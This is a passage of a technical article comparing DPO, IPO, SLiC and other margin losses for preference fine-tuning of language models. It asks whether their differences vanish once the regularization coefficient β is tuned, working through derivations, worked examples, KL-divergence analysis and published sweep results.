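# Whether the choice of margin loss matters once regularization strength is tuned

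## The losses being compared and what it means to tune them

Direct preference optimization (DPO), identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) fine-tune a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better. They are simpler substitutes for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate reward model on the judgements and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high reward. DPO, IPO and SLiC instead train the language model directly on the judged pairs with a supervised loss.

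The methods' definitions differ mainly in the shape of that loss. Each method also has a coefficient, written β here, that controls how far the model may drift from its starting point, and a badly chosen β can make any of them perform poorly. So when one method beats another in a published comparison, the cause might be the shape of its loss or a β that happened to suit it better. To find out which, someone has to tune β separately for each method and see what gap remains.

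### From preference pairs to a margin

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked preferred (y_w) and the other rejected (y_l). A typical pair is a long Reddit post with two short summaries, of which a human rater picked one. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which applied SLiC to human feedback, used 64,000 such judgements. The label records which response was preferred, but not by how much.

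Training starts from a model already fine-tuned on example answers. Developers keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference policy π_ref. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. We write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y, omitting the prompt from the notation.

The reference policy comes into RLHF through a penalty. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

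E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where r is the reward and the expectation runs over responses that π itself generates. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model shifts probability to responses the reference policy would rarely produce. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for having the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without a constraint the policy tends to lose diversity and collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

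The exact solution to this objective is the policy π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from π_ref.

Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible response. The trick in DPO is to solve for the reward instead, which gives r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z, and then to subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z cancels, leaving

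r(y_w) − r(y_l) = βρ, where ρ = log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)].

The log-ratio margin ρ measures how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. Computing it requires only four log-probabilities. The model and the reference policy are identical at the start of training, so ρ is zero for every pair.

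DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which a rater prefers y_w over y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Substituting βρ for the reward difference and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded choices gives a loss of −log σ(βρ) for each pair.

### Three functions of the same quantity

Nothing up to the last step depended on the logistic function. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, make this explicit by treating the problem as binary classification. The classifier has to tell which of the two responses won; βρ is its output, and a positive value is a correct answer. Counting errors directly gives a loss that gradient methods cannot handle, so statisticians have long used convex stand-ins, and any of these yields a preference loss of the form E[f(βρ)], averaged over the pairs in the dataset:

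- DPO: f(βρ) = log(1 + e^(−βρ)), the logistic loss, which is the same thing as −log σ(βρ)
- IPO: f(βρ) = (βρ − 1)², the squared loss
- SLiC: f(βρ) = max(0, 1 − βρ), the hinge loss familiar from support vector machines

The function f is the margin loss. IPO was originally derived to address a problem with pairs on which raters are unanimous, where the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite reward difference. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward with the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed one, and derives the squared loss from that change.

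Suppose, for example, that the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, so it favors the rejected response. Partway through training, the log-probabilities are −42 and −44. Both responses have become less likely, which is common in this kind of training, but ρ depends only on the difference between the two changes, so ρ = −2 − (−6) = 4. With β = 0.1, βρ = 0.4. The logistic loss is then log(1 + e^(−0.4)) = 0.513, the squared loss is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and the hinge loss is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

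The slopes of the losses matter more than their values, because the slope determines each update to the model. The table gives both for this pair at the start of training, at ρ = 4, and much later, when ρ has reached 20. A negative slope means the next update raises ρ.

| ρ (β = 0.1) | Logistic (DPO): loss, slope | Squared (IPO): loss, slope | Hinge (SLiC): loss, slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693, −0.050 | 1.00, −0.20 | 1.00, −0.10 |
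| 4 | 0.513, −0.040 | 0.36, −0.12 | 0.60, −0.10 |
| 20 | 0.127, −0.012 | 1.00, +0.20 | 0.00, 0.00 |

At ρ = 20, the logistic loss still pushes the margin up, as it does at every finite ρ, but only weakly. The hinge loss stopped acting on this pair at ρ = 10, and the squared loss now pulls the margin back down towards 10. The three losses therefore hold the model near the reference policy with different strengths, even though they have the same β. This strength is called effective regularization, and it depends on both the loss and β. Comparing DPO and IPO at β = 0.1 therefore does not compare them at equal regularization, and how to convert one β into the other is a separate mathematical question.

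### Two sources of confusion in the notation

Azar and colleagues wrote the IPO loss as (ρ − 1/(2τ))², with coefficient τ. Setting β = 2τ turns the common form (βρ − 1)² into 4τ²(ρ − 1/(2τ))². The constant factor 4τ² does not change the minimizer, so both versions pull each margin towards 1/(2τ) = 1/β.

At β = 0.1, the gradient of the bare original is 100 times as large as that of the common form, and the ratio changes with β. Dividing β by ten makes the slope at the start of training ten times steeper in the bare original and ten times shallower in the common form. The sampled loss that Azar and colleagues published has an extra factor of τ in front, which keeps the initial slope at −1 for any τ. With plain gradient descent, three people who sweep "the β of IPO" over the same range could therefore be running three different experiments. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each update by a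 running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor in the loss mostly cancels. Less of it cancels when the training code also clips large gradients at a fixed norm, because the scale of the loss then affects which batches are clipped.

Papers also define β differently. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, write IPO as (ρ − 1/(2β))², so their β is Azar's τ, and their IPO values need doubling to match the common form. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses (βρ − 1/2)², as do Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) in *RainbowPO*. That also puts the target at 1/(2β), but with yet another gradient scale. Using the same letter for all three methods doesn't make their values comparable either. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment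 of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, use τ throughout, but at τ = 0.1 their hinge goes flat at ρ = 10 while their squared loss has its minimum at ρ = 5. A factor of two is small compared with the range of a typical sweep, but not compared with some of the reported differences in best β between methods.

SLiC has a bigger ambiguity. The loss in *SLiC-HF* is

max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ log π(y_ref)

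where y_ref is a target response, such as one from the fine-tuning data. There is no reference policy in it. The supervised term at the end, weighted by λ, does the job of keeping the model close to its starting point, and Zhao and colleagues liked that this saves holding a second copy of the weights in memory. The hinge applies to the raw gap between the two log-probabilities. In the example above that gap is −42 − (−44) = 2, so with the margin of 1 that they used, the original hinge loss is already zero and the pair contributes nothing more, whereas the version with reference ratios still stands at 0.6.

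Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced the version with ratios in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They divided each probability by the reference policy's, set δ to the inverse of the coefficient that multiplies the margin, and dropped the supervised term because it did not significantly improve their results. Calandriello and colleagues say they mean this normalized hinge by "SLiC", and Tang and colleagues also leave out the supervised term. This version fits E[f(βρ)] and is the one researchers usually compare with DPO and IPO. Results for it may not apply to the 2023 original.

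### What else changes from method to method

New preference methods rarely change only the function f. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao and colleagues sorted the components of more than ten DPO variants into seven categories. One of these is f, which they call the link function.

Many of the other ingredients change the margin itself. SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length and uses no reference policy, so it applies the same logistic function as DPO to a different quantity. Methods also differ in whether they score responses in pairs. DPO, IPO and SLiC do, so adding a constant to both responses' scores leaves the loss unchanged. Pointwise methods are sensitive to such a shift because they push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately.

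A result that SimPO beats DPO, or that pairwise methods beat pointwise ones, is therefore evidence about the margin or the scoring. It has little bearing on whether the logistic function is better than the squared one. A clean comparison of those two functions varies only f, holds ρ, the data and the starting model fixed, and tunes β separately for each function.

### Win rates, over-optimization and tuning

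"Best" is usually measured by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The judge may be a person, a model trained on human preferences or a prompted language model. Zhao and colleagues counted how often a ranking model ranked their models' summaries above human-written ones. Their fine-tuned starting model won 45% of the time and their best SLiC variant won 86%.

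A win rate depends on the opponent and the task. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for two tasks and evaluated it before any preference training. It won 35.6% of comparisons on Reddit summaries and about 5% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. Length also affects win rates, because judges tend to prefer long answers and preference training tends to produce them. The summaries in *SLiC-HF* grew from about 24 words to between 37 and 41. A length-controlled win rate corrects for this statistically, and the correction can change which method appears to be ahead.

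Training longer or with weaker regularization does not keep improving the win rate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) plots win rate against KL divergence for models trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC. Win rate typically rose at first and then fell as the model moved further from the reference policy. This fall is called over-optimization. The training loss may keep improving throughout, because it depends only on the pairs in the dataset, while the model's outputs become unlike the responses in those pairs. For the same reason, β controls KL divergence only indirectly. The losses constrain ρ on the dataset's responses, but KL divergence is an average over the model's own responses.

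β is not the only brake, either. Every run begins at ρ = 0, so anything that limits how far the parameters travel also keeps the model near the reference policy. A lower learning rate does this, and so does stopping early. For the logistic loss the dependence is especially plain. If every label for a pair points the same way, the loss has no minimum at any finite ρ, and where the margin ends up depends on when training ends. Azar and colleagues ran DPO on a toy problem with three responses for 18,000 steps, and it converged to always giving the same response at every τ they tried; they mention early stopping as a practical remedy. Zhao and colleagues ran into something similar with SLiC. When they trained directly on the human-labelled pairs, the loss fell as expected but the summaries kept getting longer without settling, and they relied on a ranking model to pick a good checkpoint. The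 β in a hyperparameter table is thus the best β for one learning rate and one length of training, and might be a poor choice for another.

Tuning can involve quite different amounts of work. At the low end, a team tries a few values of β and keeps the default learning rate. Gorbatovski and colleagues swept at least six values of β for each method and, for most methods, three or four learning rates. Tang and colleagues also evaluated checkpoints throughout training, so their search also covered when to stop. A method's peak score is its best result over all the settings tried, and the maximum of many noisy measurements is biased upward, so a method tested at twice as many settings has a small advantage regardless of its loss function.

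### Three versions of the claim

"The loss doesn't matter once you tune β" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one need not be evidence for another.

The weakest version of the claim is that the methods' best scores match to within noise once each is tuned. Someone who only wants a good model needs no more than this, and ordinary benchmark tables are enough to test it. Even this version is disputed. Zhao and colleagues report in *RainbowPO* that DPO still beat IPO on AlpacaEval 2 after they searched parameters for each separately.

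A stronger version of the claim is that the losses have the same quality–KL frontier. A method's frontier is the best quality it reaches at each level of KL divergence from the reference policy, traced by varying β and training time. Methods with the same frontier also have the same peak quality, but the converse doesn't hold. For example, IPO and DPO could reach the same top win rate with one of them at twice the KL divergence of the other. That difference would matter to a developer who wants to preserve the original model's other abilities. Testing this version requires KL measurements across many runs, which most benchmark papers don't provide.

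In the strongest version, for any β in one loss, some β in another produces the same trained policy, response by response. The choice of f would then be only a matter of notation. This version implies both of the weaker ones, but it could easily be false while they are true, since two models can win equally often at the same KL divergence and still write different answers.

None of the three implies that the methods are equally easy to tune. Two losses can have the same peak, frontier and even set of reachable policies when one works over a wide range of β and the other only in a narrow band. The loss with the wider range would still be the better choice for anyone limited to two runs.

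The same-policy version also needs careful wording, because even a single loss does not determine a single policy. Rafailov and colleagues show this in their over-optimization paper with an example that has three possible responses and a dataset in which the first and second each beat the other once. With a uniform reference policy, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the first two responses have equal probability. A policy that splits all the probability between those two meets this condition, and so does one that puts nearly all of it on the third response, which never appears in the data. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so they leave far more room for policies to differ at the same loss, and two runs of DPO could in principle end at different minimizers. The strong claim can therefore sensibly assert only that two losses lead to the same policy from the same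 starting model, with the same data and optimizer, after a stated amount of training.

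## What the mathematics predicts about matching one loss to another

That narrower claim is true in the limit of small margins, where every smooth margin loss behaves like a squared loss and a short formula gives the β at which two losses agree. The formula becomes less accurate as the margins grow, and for some pairs of losses no other β restores the agreement.

### Small margins

Training starts at ρ = 0, so that is the place to expand the loss. To second order,

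f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·βρ + ½·f″(0)·β²ρ²

and the training loss is the average of this over the dataset. The usual losses all slope downwards at zero, so f′(0) is negative and the linear term falls as ρ rises. That term does the preference learning. The quadratic term grows when ρ moves away from zero in either direction, provided f″(0) is positive, so it holds the model near the reference policy. Completing the square combines the two:

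f(βρ) ≈ constant + k·(β′ρ − 1)², with β′ = β·f″(0)/|f′(0)| and k = f′(0)²/(2f″(0))

Apart from the constants, this is IPO's loss with β′ in place of β. Tang and colleagues derived the correspondence for their whole family of losses. It applies to the course of training as well as to final scores. As long as the approximation holds, a loss and its squared counterpart have proportional slopes on every pair, so gradient descent with a suitably rescaled learning rate produces the same sequence of policies under either loss.

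The table applies the formula to the six losses that Tang and colleagues studied, with z standing for βρ. Three are the familiar ones, and the other three come from older work on classification: the exponential loss that AdaBoost minimizes, a truncated quadratic loss that stays flat once it reaches zero, and the Savage loss, which is known for tolerating outliers.

| Loss | f(z) | f′(0) | f″(0) | β′/β | Target margin of the matching squared loss, at β = 0.1 |
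|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 20 |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | −2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | −2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 20 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | −1 | 0 | 0 | none |

DPO at β = 0.1 therefore matches a squared loss at β′ = 0.05, which has its minimum at a margin of 1/0.05 = 20, or τ = 0.025 in IPO's original notation. Running both methods at β = 0.1 gives IPO a target margin of only 10 and so regularizes it more strongly than DPO. In the sweep by Tang and colleagues, the squared loss did peak at a lower β than the logistic loss, but by a factor closer to ten than the predicted two.

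The formula fails for the hinge loss, which is a straight line until βρ = 1. Its expansion contains only the linear term, so the formula gives β′ = 0, which would mean a squared loss with its target infinitely far away. But the hinge stops pushing the margin up at ρ = 1/β, where the squared loss with the same β has its minimum, so a sensible conversion between the two would leave β unchanged. The formula errs in the opposite direction for the exponential loss, whose ratio of 1 suggests that it regularizes as strongly as the squared loss, even though it never stops pushing the margin up.

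Savage is unusual in the family because it is concave for βρ below −log 2, or about −0.69. A pair that the model gets badly wrong can therefore receive a smaller gradient than one it gets slightly wrong, which limits the influence of mislabelled pairs. The concavity doesn't affect the expansion at zero.

The next table compares the slopes of three losses that the formula treats as equivalent, to show how far from zero the match holds. The squared loss is multiplied by its factor k = ½ so that all three have the same slope at zero.

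| ρ | Logistic, β = 0.1 | ½ × squared, β = 0.05 | Exponential, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| 4 | −0.040 | −0.040 | −0.041 |
| 10 | −0.027 | −0.025 | −0.030 |
| 20 | −0.012 | 0 | −0.018 |
| 30 | −0.005 | +0.025 | −0.011 |

The slopes of the logistic and squared losses stay within about 7% of each other up to ρ = 10. They agree this closely because the logistic loss has no third-order term in its expansion at zero. At ρ = 20 the slope of the squared loss has fallen to zero, while the logistic loss retains about a quarter of its initial slope. Beyond that, the two slopes have opposite signs.

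Real runs can go well past this point. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) reports an average margin of 73 at the end of a long DPO run whose best β was 0.1. The expansion describes the beginning of such a run but is of little use for describing the end.

### Pairs on which raters disagree

For large margins it helps to ask where each loss would finally come to rest. Suppose raters prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability p, and the dataset contains many judgements of this pair. The average loss is then

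p·f(z) + (1 − p)·f(−z)

where z = βρ and ρ is the margin of y₁ over y₂. Setting the derivative to zero gives the resting point. For the logistic loss it is log[p/(1 − p)], called the logit of p. For the exponential loss it is half the logit. The squared loss comes to rest at 2p − 1, and the hinge at +1 or −1 according to the sign of 2p − 1.

| p | Logistic | Exponential | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
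| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 1 or more |

Minimizing any of the losses ranks the same response higher, but the size of the margin depends on the loss. Statisticians call the shared ranking property Bayes consistency, and for convex differentiable losses it follows from f′(0) < 0.

None of these resting points depends on β. The margin at the minimum is the number in the table divided by β, so f determines the relative sizes of different pairs' margins, and β scales them all by the same factor. Tang and colleagues prove more generally that the policy that minimizes the preference loss is the one RLHF would find for a reward model trained with the same f. Changing f therefore changes the reward, while β controls how strongly the policy follows it.

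This gives a simple test of whether a conversion exists. Under the logistic loss, the margin of a pair with p = 0.99 is 11.3 times that of a pair with p = 0.6. The exponential loss gives the same ratio, and halving β converts logistic to exponential exactly. The Savage loss is minimized at the logit of p, as the logistic loss is, so it needs no conversion. The ratio is 4.9 under the squared loss and 1 under the hinge loss. Changing β doesn't change these ratios, so neither loss can be converted to the logistic.

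Near p = ½ the logit is approximately 2(2p − 1), which gives the same factor of one half as the expansion. At p = 0.6, DPO with β = 0.1 is minimized at a margin of 4.1, and the squared loss with β = 0.05 at 4.0. The margins are 22 and 16 at p = 0.9, and 46 and 19.6 at p = 0.99. Making the two losses agree at p = 0.9 would require setting the squared loss's β to 0.36 times DPO's instead of 0.5 times. The squared loss would then move near-ties further than DPO does and clear wins less far. The best conversion factor therefore depends on how much the raters agree, and no single factor is exact for a dataset that mixes near-ties with clear wins.

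With more than two responses to a prompt, the margin between the first and third responses must equal the sum of the other two margins. If the first response beats the second 90% of the time and the second beats the third 90% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model the first beats the third 98.8% of the time. The logits of these probabilities are 2.2, 2.2 and 4.4, which add up. The margins that minimize the squared loss on each pair separately are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.98, which don't add up, so the best joint fit is 0.59, 0.59 and 1.18 if the dataset contains every pair equally often. In general, the squared loss's solution scores each response by the average probability that it beats a response from the dataset, as Azar and colleagues show.

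They also describe an example with four responses and partly circular preferences, in which IPO at τ = 0.1 favored one response and DPO another. When all pairs are equally common, the logistic loss at its minimum predicts the correct total number of wins for each response. It therefore ranks responses by average win rate, as the squared loss does. In this example, both losses should favor the response that IPO picked. The disagreement would have to come from uneven sampling or incomplete training, not from a difference between the minimizers' rankings that no β could remove.

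### Unanimous preferences

The last row of the resting-point table shows the case that led Azar and colleagues to propose IPO. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and raters who always choose the first response, DPO's minimizer gives that response probability 1 regardless of τ. IPO's minimizer gives it probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1.

Datasets often show unanimous labels even though raters seldom all agree. If the true p is 0.8, three independent labels all favor the better response about half the time, and a single label cannot show disagreement.

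The toy problem mentioned earlier, on which DPO always converged to a single response, shows what training does in this situation. It is a bandit, a problem with no prompt in which the policy is just a probability for each action, here a, b and c. In the dataset, a beat b, b beat c and a beat c, once each, and the reference policy was uniform. Azar and colleagues trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01 and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. DPO always converged to a, whereas IPO's final policy depended on τ and stayed close to uniform when regularization was strong. DPO also drives the probability of an action that never wins to zero. Azar and colleagues expect this to be the more common problem in real data, where many responses appear only once.

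The squared loss can be solved by hand here. Relative to the reference policy, the log-probabilities of a, b and c shift by 2/(3β), 0 and −2/(3β), apart from a common constant. At β = 1, the policy chooses a, b and c with probabilities of 56%, 29% and 15%. At β = 0.1, it chooses a 99.9% of the time. IPO can therefore also become almost deterministic, but only if β is low enough.

Tang and colleagues ran the same bandit with all six losses. At β = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses converged to always choosing a, and the squared, truncated quadratic and hinge losses did not. The expansion table instead groups the exponential loss with the squared loss. Even losses with the same ratio can produce different policies. With small gradient steps from the uniform policy, the truncated quadratic ends near 67%, 24% and 9% at β = 1, because it never reduces the margin between a and c once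 that margin has passed its target.

These results describe where training ends if it runs long enough. For a unanimous pair under plain gradient descent, the slope of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so after t steps the margin has grown only as log(t)/β. DPO's minimizer doesn't depend on β in this case, but the policy after any fixed number of steps does depend on β. Adam partly offsets this slowdown by rescaling small gradients.

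Whether language models behave like the bandit depends on how much they share between pairs. A bandit policy can fit each label separately because it has a free parameter for every action, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every pair. If the model cannot distinguish two similar pairs with opposite labels, it has to treat them as a case with p below 1. Tang and colleagues note that real preferences are almost never deterministic and that the logistic loss behaves reasonably well in practice. Azar and colleagues worry instead that the model will memorize labels, a concern that should apply more as the model gets larger and makes more passes over the data.

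### Why no choice of f controls KL divergence

Keeping ρ small on the dataset's pairs is not the same as keeping KL divergence small, and the difference matters for matching losses by how far they move the model.

In the expansion, the penalty is proportional to the average of ½ρ² over pairs from the dataset. Call the distribution of those responses μ. To compare this penalty with KL divergence, write u(y) for log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Then

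∇KL(π, π_ref) = E[u(y)·∇u(y)]

where y comes from the model itself. A second term drops out because probabilities always sum to one. Now take two independent responses from the model, so that ρ = u(y) − u(y′), and average the gradient of ½ρ² over such pairs. The cross terms vanish for the same reason, which leaves 2·E[u·∇u], or twice the gradient of the KL divergence. (Tang and colleagues state the result without the 2, which makes no difference to their argument.)

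The two penalties therefore have the same form, but KL divergence penalizes squared margins on responses the model currently produces, while a preference loss penalizes them on the dataset's responses, which stay fixed throughout training. Changing f reweights the dataset pairs but cannot add a response the dataset lacks.

Tang and colleagues built a small counterexample to show that lowering the dataset penalty need not lower the KL divergence. The reference policy is a distribution on a line with three humps, at −0.8, 0 and 0.8. The policy is the same distribution shifted by c, and the dataset consists of three narrow clusters at random positions. Both penalties are zero at c = 0, but the dataset penalty has other local minima at values of c far from zero, so gradient descent on it can get stuck where the KL divergence is still large. They needed at most five random draws of the clusters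 to find such a case.

They then tracked both quantities while training language models of about 700 million parameters to summarize. With large β, the two moved together as the dataset penalty went from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30, so an absolute change in the penalty came with a change about ten times as large in KL. With small β, the dataset penalty grew quickly and was a poor predictor of KL. All six losses showed the same pattern, though KL varied slightly more with the logistic loss.

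Training starts at the reference policy, where the dataset penalty and the KL penalty are both zero. A β conversion that equalizes the dataset penalty should therefore roughly equalize KL as well while regularization is strong, but the derivation does not establish this when regularization is weak.

### Many policies with the same loss

The lack of data about other responses also explains why a loss can have many minimizers, as in the earlier three-response example for DPO. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single solution when the dataset's responses cover everything the reference policy can produce. In their example without full coverage, the reference policy is uniform over three responses, and the dataset compares only the first two. IPO then fixes the ratio of those two responses' probabilities but leaves the third response's probability free.

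With β = 1 and unanimous raters, the first response must be e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the second. Policies that satisfy this all have the same loss, but their KL divergences range from about 0.07, when the third response has 36% of the probability, to almost 1.10, when it has nearly all of it. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which a policy attains the smallest possible IPO loss while its KL divergence is unbounded. This can happen if the reference policy gives the unseen response zero probability.

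*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) concludes that IPO's regularization fails whenever the data impose too few constraints, which is almost always the case according to its analysis. This limits the argument for IPO, because the squared loss keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities close to its reference value, even when raters are unanimous, but doesn't keep either probability close to its own reference value.

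The problem is common to every margin loss. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in their over-optimization paper by treating each preference pair as a vector, with +1 at the preferred response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 at every other possible response. The loss depends on the policy only through the dot products of these vectors with log π − log π_ref. There are vastly more possible responses than pairs, so many changes to the log-probabilities leave every dot product unchanged. For example, the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair can fall by the same amount, if neither response occurs in another pair. The probability this frees must go to other responses, which can be outside the dataset.

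Their proposition states that if such a change exists among the dataset's responses, and every prompt has at least one response that the dataset lacks, then infinitely many minimizers put weight on unseen responses. For the logistic loss, the result applies only if a minimizer exists, which requires some conflict among the labels. The argument does not use the function f anywhere else.

To see whether training reaches the bad minimizers that the proof shows exist, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on a small tree of decisions with three choices at each step, which roughly imitates choosing tokens one by one. The data consisted of a single preference between two paths. They trained a recurrent network on the preferred path and then applied each loss. Under all three losses, the network moved substantial probability onto paths not in the data, and the probabilities of both paths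 in the data fell.

Something similar happens with real language models. If the dataset covers every response, the policy that minimizes the IPO loss has the best trade-off between its win rate against the dataset's responses and its KL divergence. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports an experiment where this prediction failed. The dataset's responses came from a strong model, and in theory offline IPO should have produced better ones, but quality barely rose as KL divergence increased. The paper's explanation is that the strong model's responses covered only a small part of the space of possible responses.

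The resting points calculated earlier therefore predict a model's behavior only on pairs in the dataset. Its behavior elsewhere depends on its architecture, its starting point and the optimizer's path. Two losses with the same minimizers, such as the logistic and the exponential after halving β, can still lead to different policies.

### The theoretical case for the squared loss

Agarwal and colleagues show that the losses differ and argue that the squared loss is better because of its curvature. If a loss is nearly flat around its minimum, a policy can get very close to the lowest loss and still have margins far from the right ones.

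They take as their benchmark the policy π* whose margins sit at the resting point for every pair, and assume that the model can represent it. Suppose the trained policy π has an average loss within ε of the benchmark's. Then the theorem is

E[KL(π*, π)] ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2)·(Cε/c)

Here c is the curvature of the loss around the optimum, R bounds the size of the margins, and C measures how well the dataset covers the responses π* would give. The proof first uses c to show that a small excess loss implies a small error in the margins on the dataset. It then uses C to extend that bound to the benchmark's responses.

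The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. The truncated quadratic has curvature only below its target, and the hinge has none away from its kink. For the logistic loss, c shrinks exponentially as R grows, so the bound becomes very weak when margins are large.

Tuning β does not remove this difference. At the logistic loss's resting point, its curvature with respect to βρ is p(1 − p) at every β, which is 0.24 for a pair with p = 0.6 but 0.0099 at p = 0.99. The squared loss always has a curvature of 2. The gap is smaller than it looks for near-ties, because the two losses have the same curvature with respect to ρ at zero if they are matched by the expansion, with the factor k included. The predicted advantage therefore comes mainly from clear wins, where the resting points also diverge.

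The theorem does not show which loss is better. Each loss has its own target policy π*, and the theorem bounds how reliably training reaches that policy, so the easier target to reach could be the worse one. Agarwal and colleagues partly acknowledge this. The squared loss recovers a true reward if the probability of preferring a response rises linearly with the reward difference, an assumption they consider less realistic than Bradley–Terry. The result is also an upper bound, so a looser bound for one loss doesn't imply a larger error. Exponential factors of this kind appear throughout the analysis of logistic models, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes the one in its own bounds as crude.

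In a more direct experiment in the same paper, Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarize Reddit posts with the logistic and the squared loss, trying β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for each. At regular intervals, a prompted Gemini 1.0 Ultra model compared the summaries with those of the starting model. Win rates rose at a similar pace under both losses and peaked after a similar number of steps, about 2,000 for the logistic loss. They then collapsed under the logistic loss but roughly held their level under the squared loss. Removing the reference policy from the margin made the squared loss perform slightly but consistently worse, and the logistic loss collapsed either way.

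The margins at the end of training fit the theory. They averaged 73 for DPO and less than 5 for IPO, and the estimated curvatures were 0.00066 and 2. With β = 0.1, a margin of 73 corresponds to p = 0.9993, so DPO had fitted the training pairs as if the raters were almost unanimous, much as in the bandit. The log-probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses also fell sharply under DPO, but only mildly under IPO's squared loss. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the sharp fall caused the collapse.

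Unequal regularization, in the sense of the expansion, does not fully explain the gap. The results for the logistic loss (DPO) are from β = 0.1, its best value, and those for the squared loss (IPO) are from β = 0.5, although IPO did about equally well at all three values tested. By the expansion, DPO at 0.1 matches a squared loss at 0.05, so IPO was regularized about ten times as strongly. But the logistic setting that matches IPO at 0.5 is β = 1.0, which was also tested and did worse than 0.1.

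However, three values make a coarse grid, and the best one for DPO was at its edge. Anyone who evaluates checkpoints would also have stopped DPO near step 2,000, before the collapse. The experiment is good evidence that the squared loss works better than DPO when training runs too long, but weaker evidence that it reaches a higher peak when the stopping point is tuned along with β.

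## A sweep of six losses against a simulated judge

Two losses at three values of β are too few to locate a peak. Tang and colleagues tested six losses at nine values of β and found that all six perform similarly once β is tuned for each. This is the main source of the claim that differences between the losses are explained by β. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, a follow-up by much of the same team, focuses on IPO and cites this similarity as a reason to expect its results to carry over to other losses.

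### How the simulated judge works

Human raters are too slow and expensive to compare hundreds of models. Tang and colleagues replaced them with an 11-billion-parameter T5X model trained on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, adapting a design from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton's work on reward models. They used this "golden" preference model as the ground truth, both to relabel all the training pairs and to evaluate the final policies. A policy therefore cannot lose points merely because the judge's preferences differ from the raters'.

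The golden model compares two summaries at a time, so the policies needed an opponent. Tang and colleagues trained one, the "golden policy", with online IPO, in which the model generates its own pairs during training and the golden model labels them. The policies under test were trained only on the fixed, relabelled pairs, and even the best of them won only about 12 to 14% of their comparisons.

The values of β were 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100. Each run lasted 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ or 3 × 10⁻⁵, with an evaluation every 2,000 steps. If every combination ran to the end, there were 180 checkpoints per loss and 1,080 in total. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 92,820 training pairs in the summarization dataset, so with batches of 32 a run passes over the data about seven times.

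### Similar curves, measured coarsely

Under every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The six sets of points largely overlapped when Tang and colleagues plotted them together, and they peaked at a similar win rate and KL divergence.

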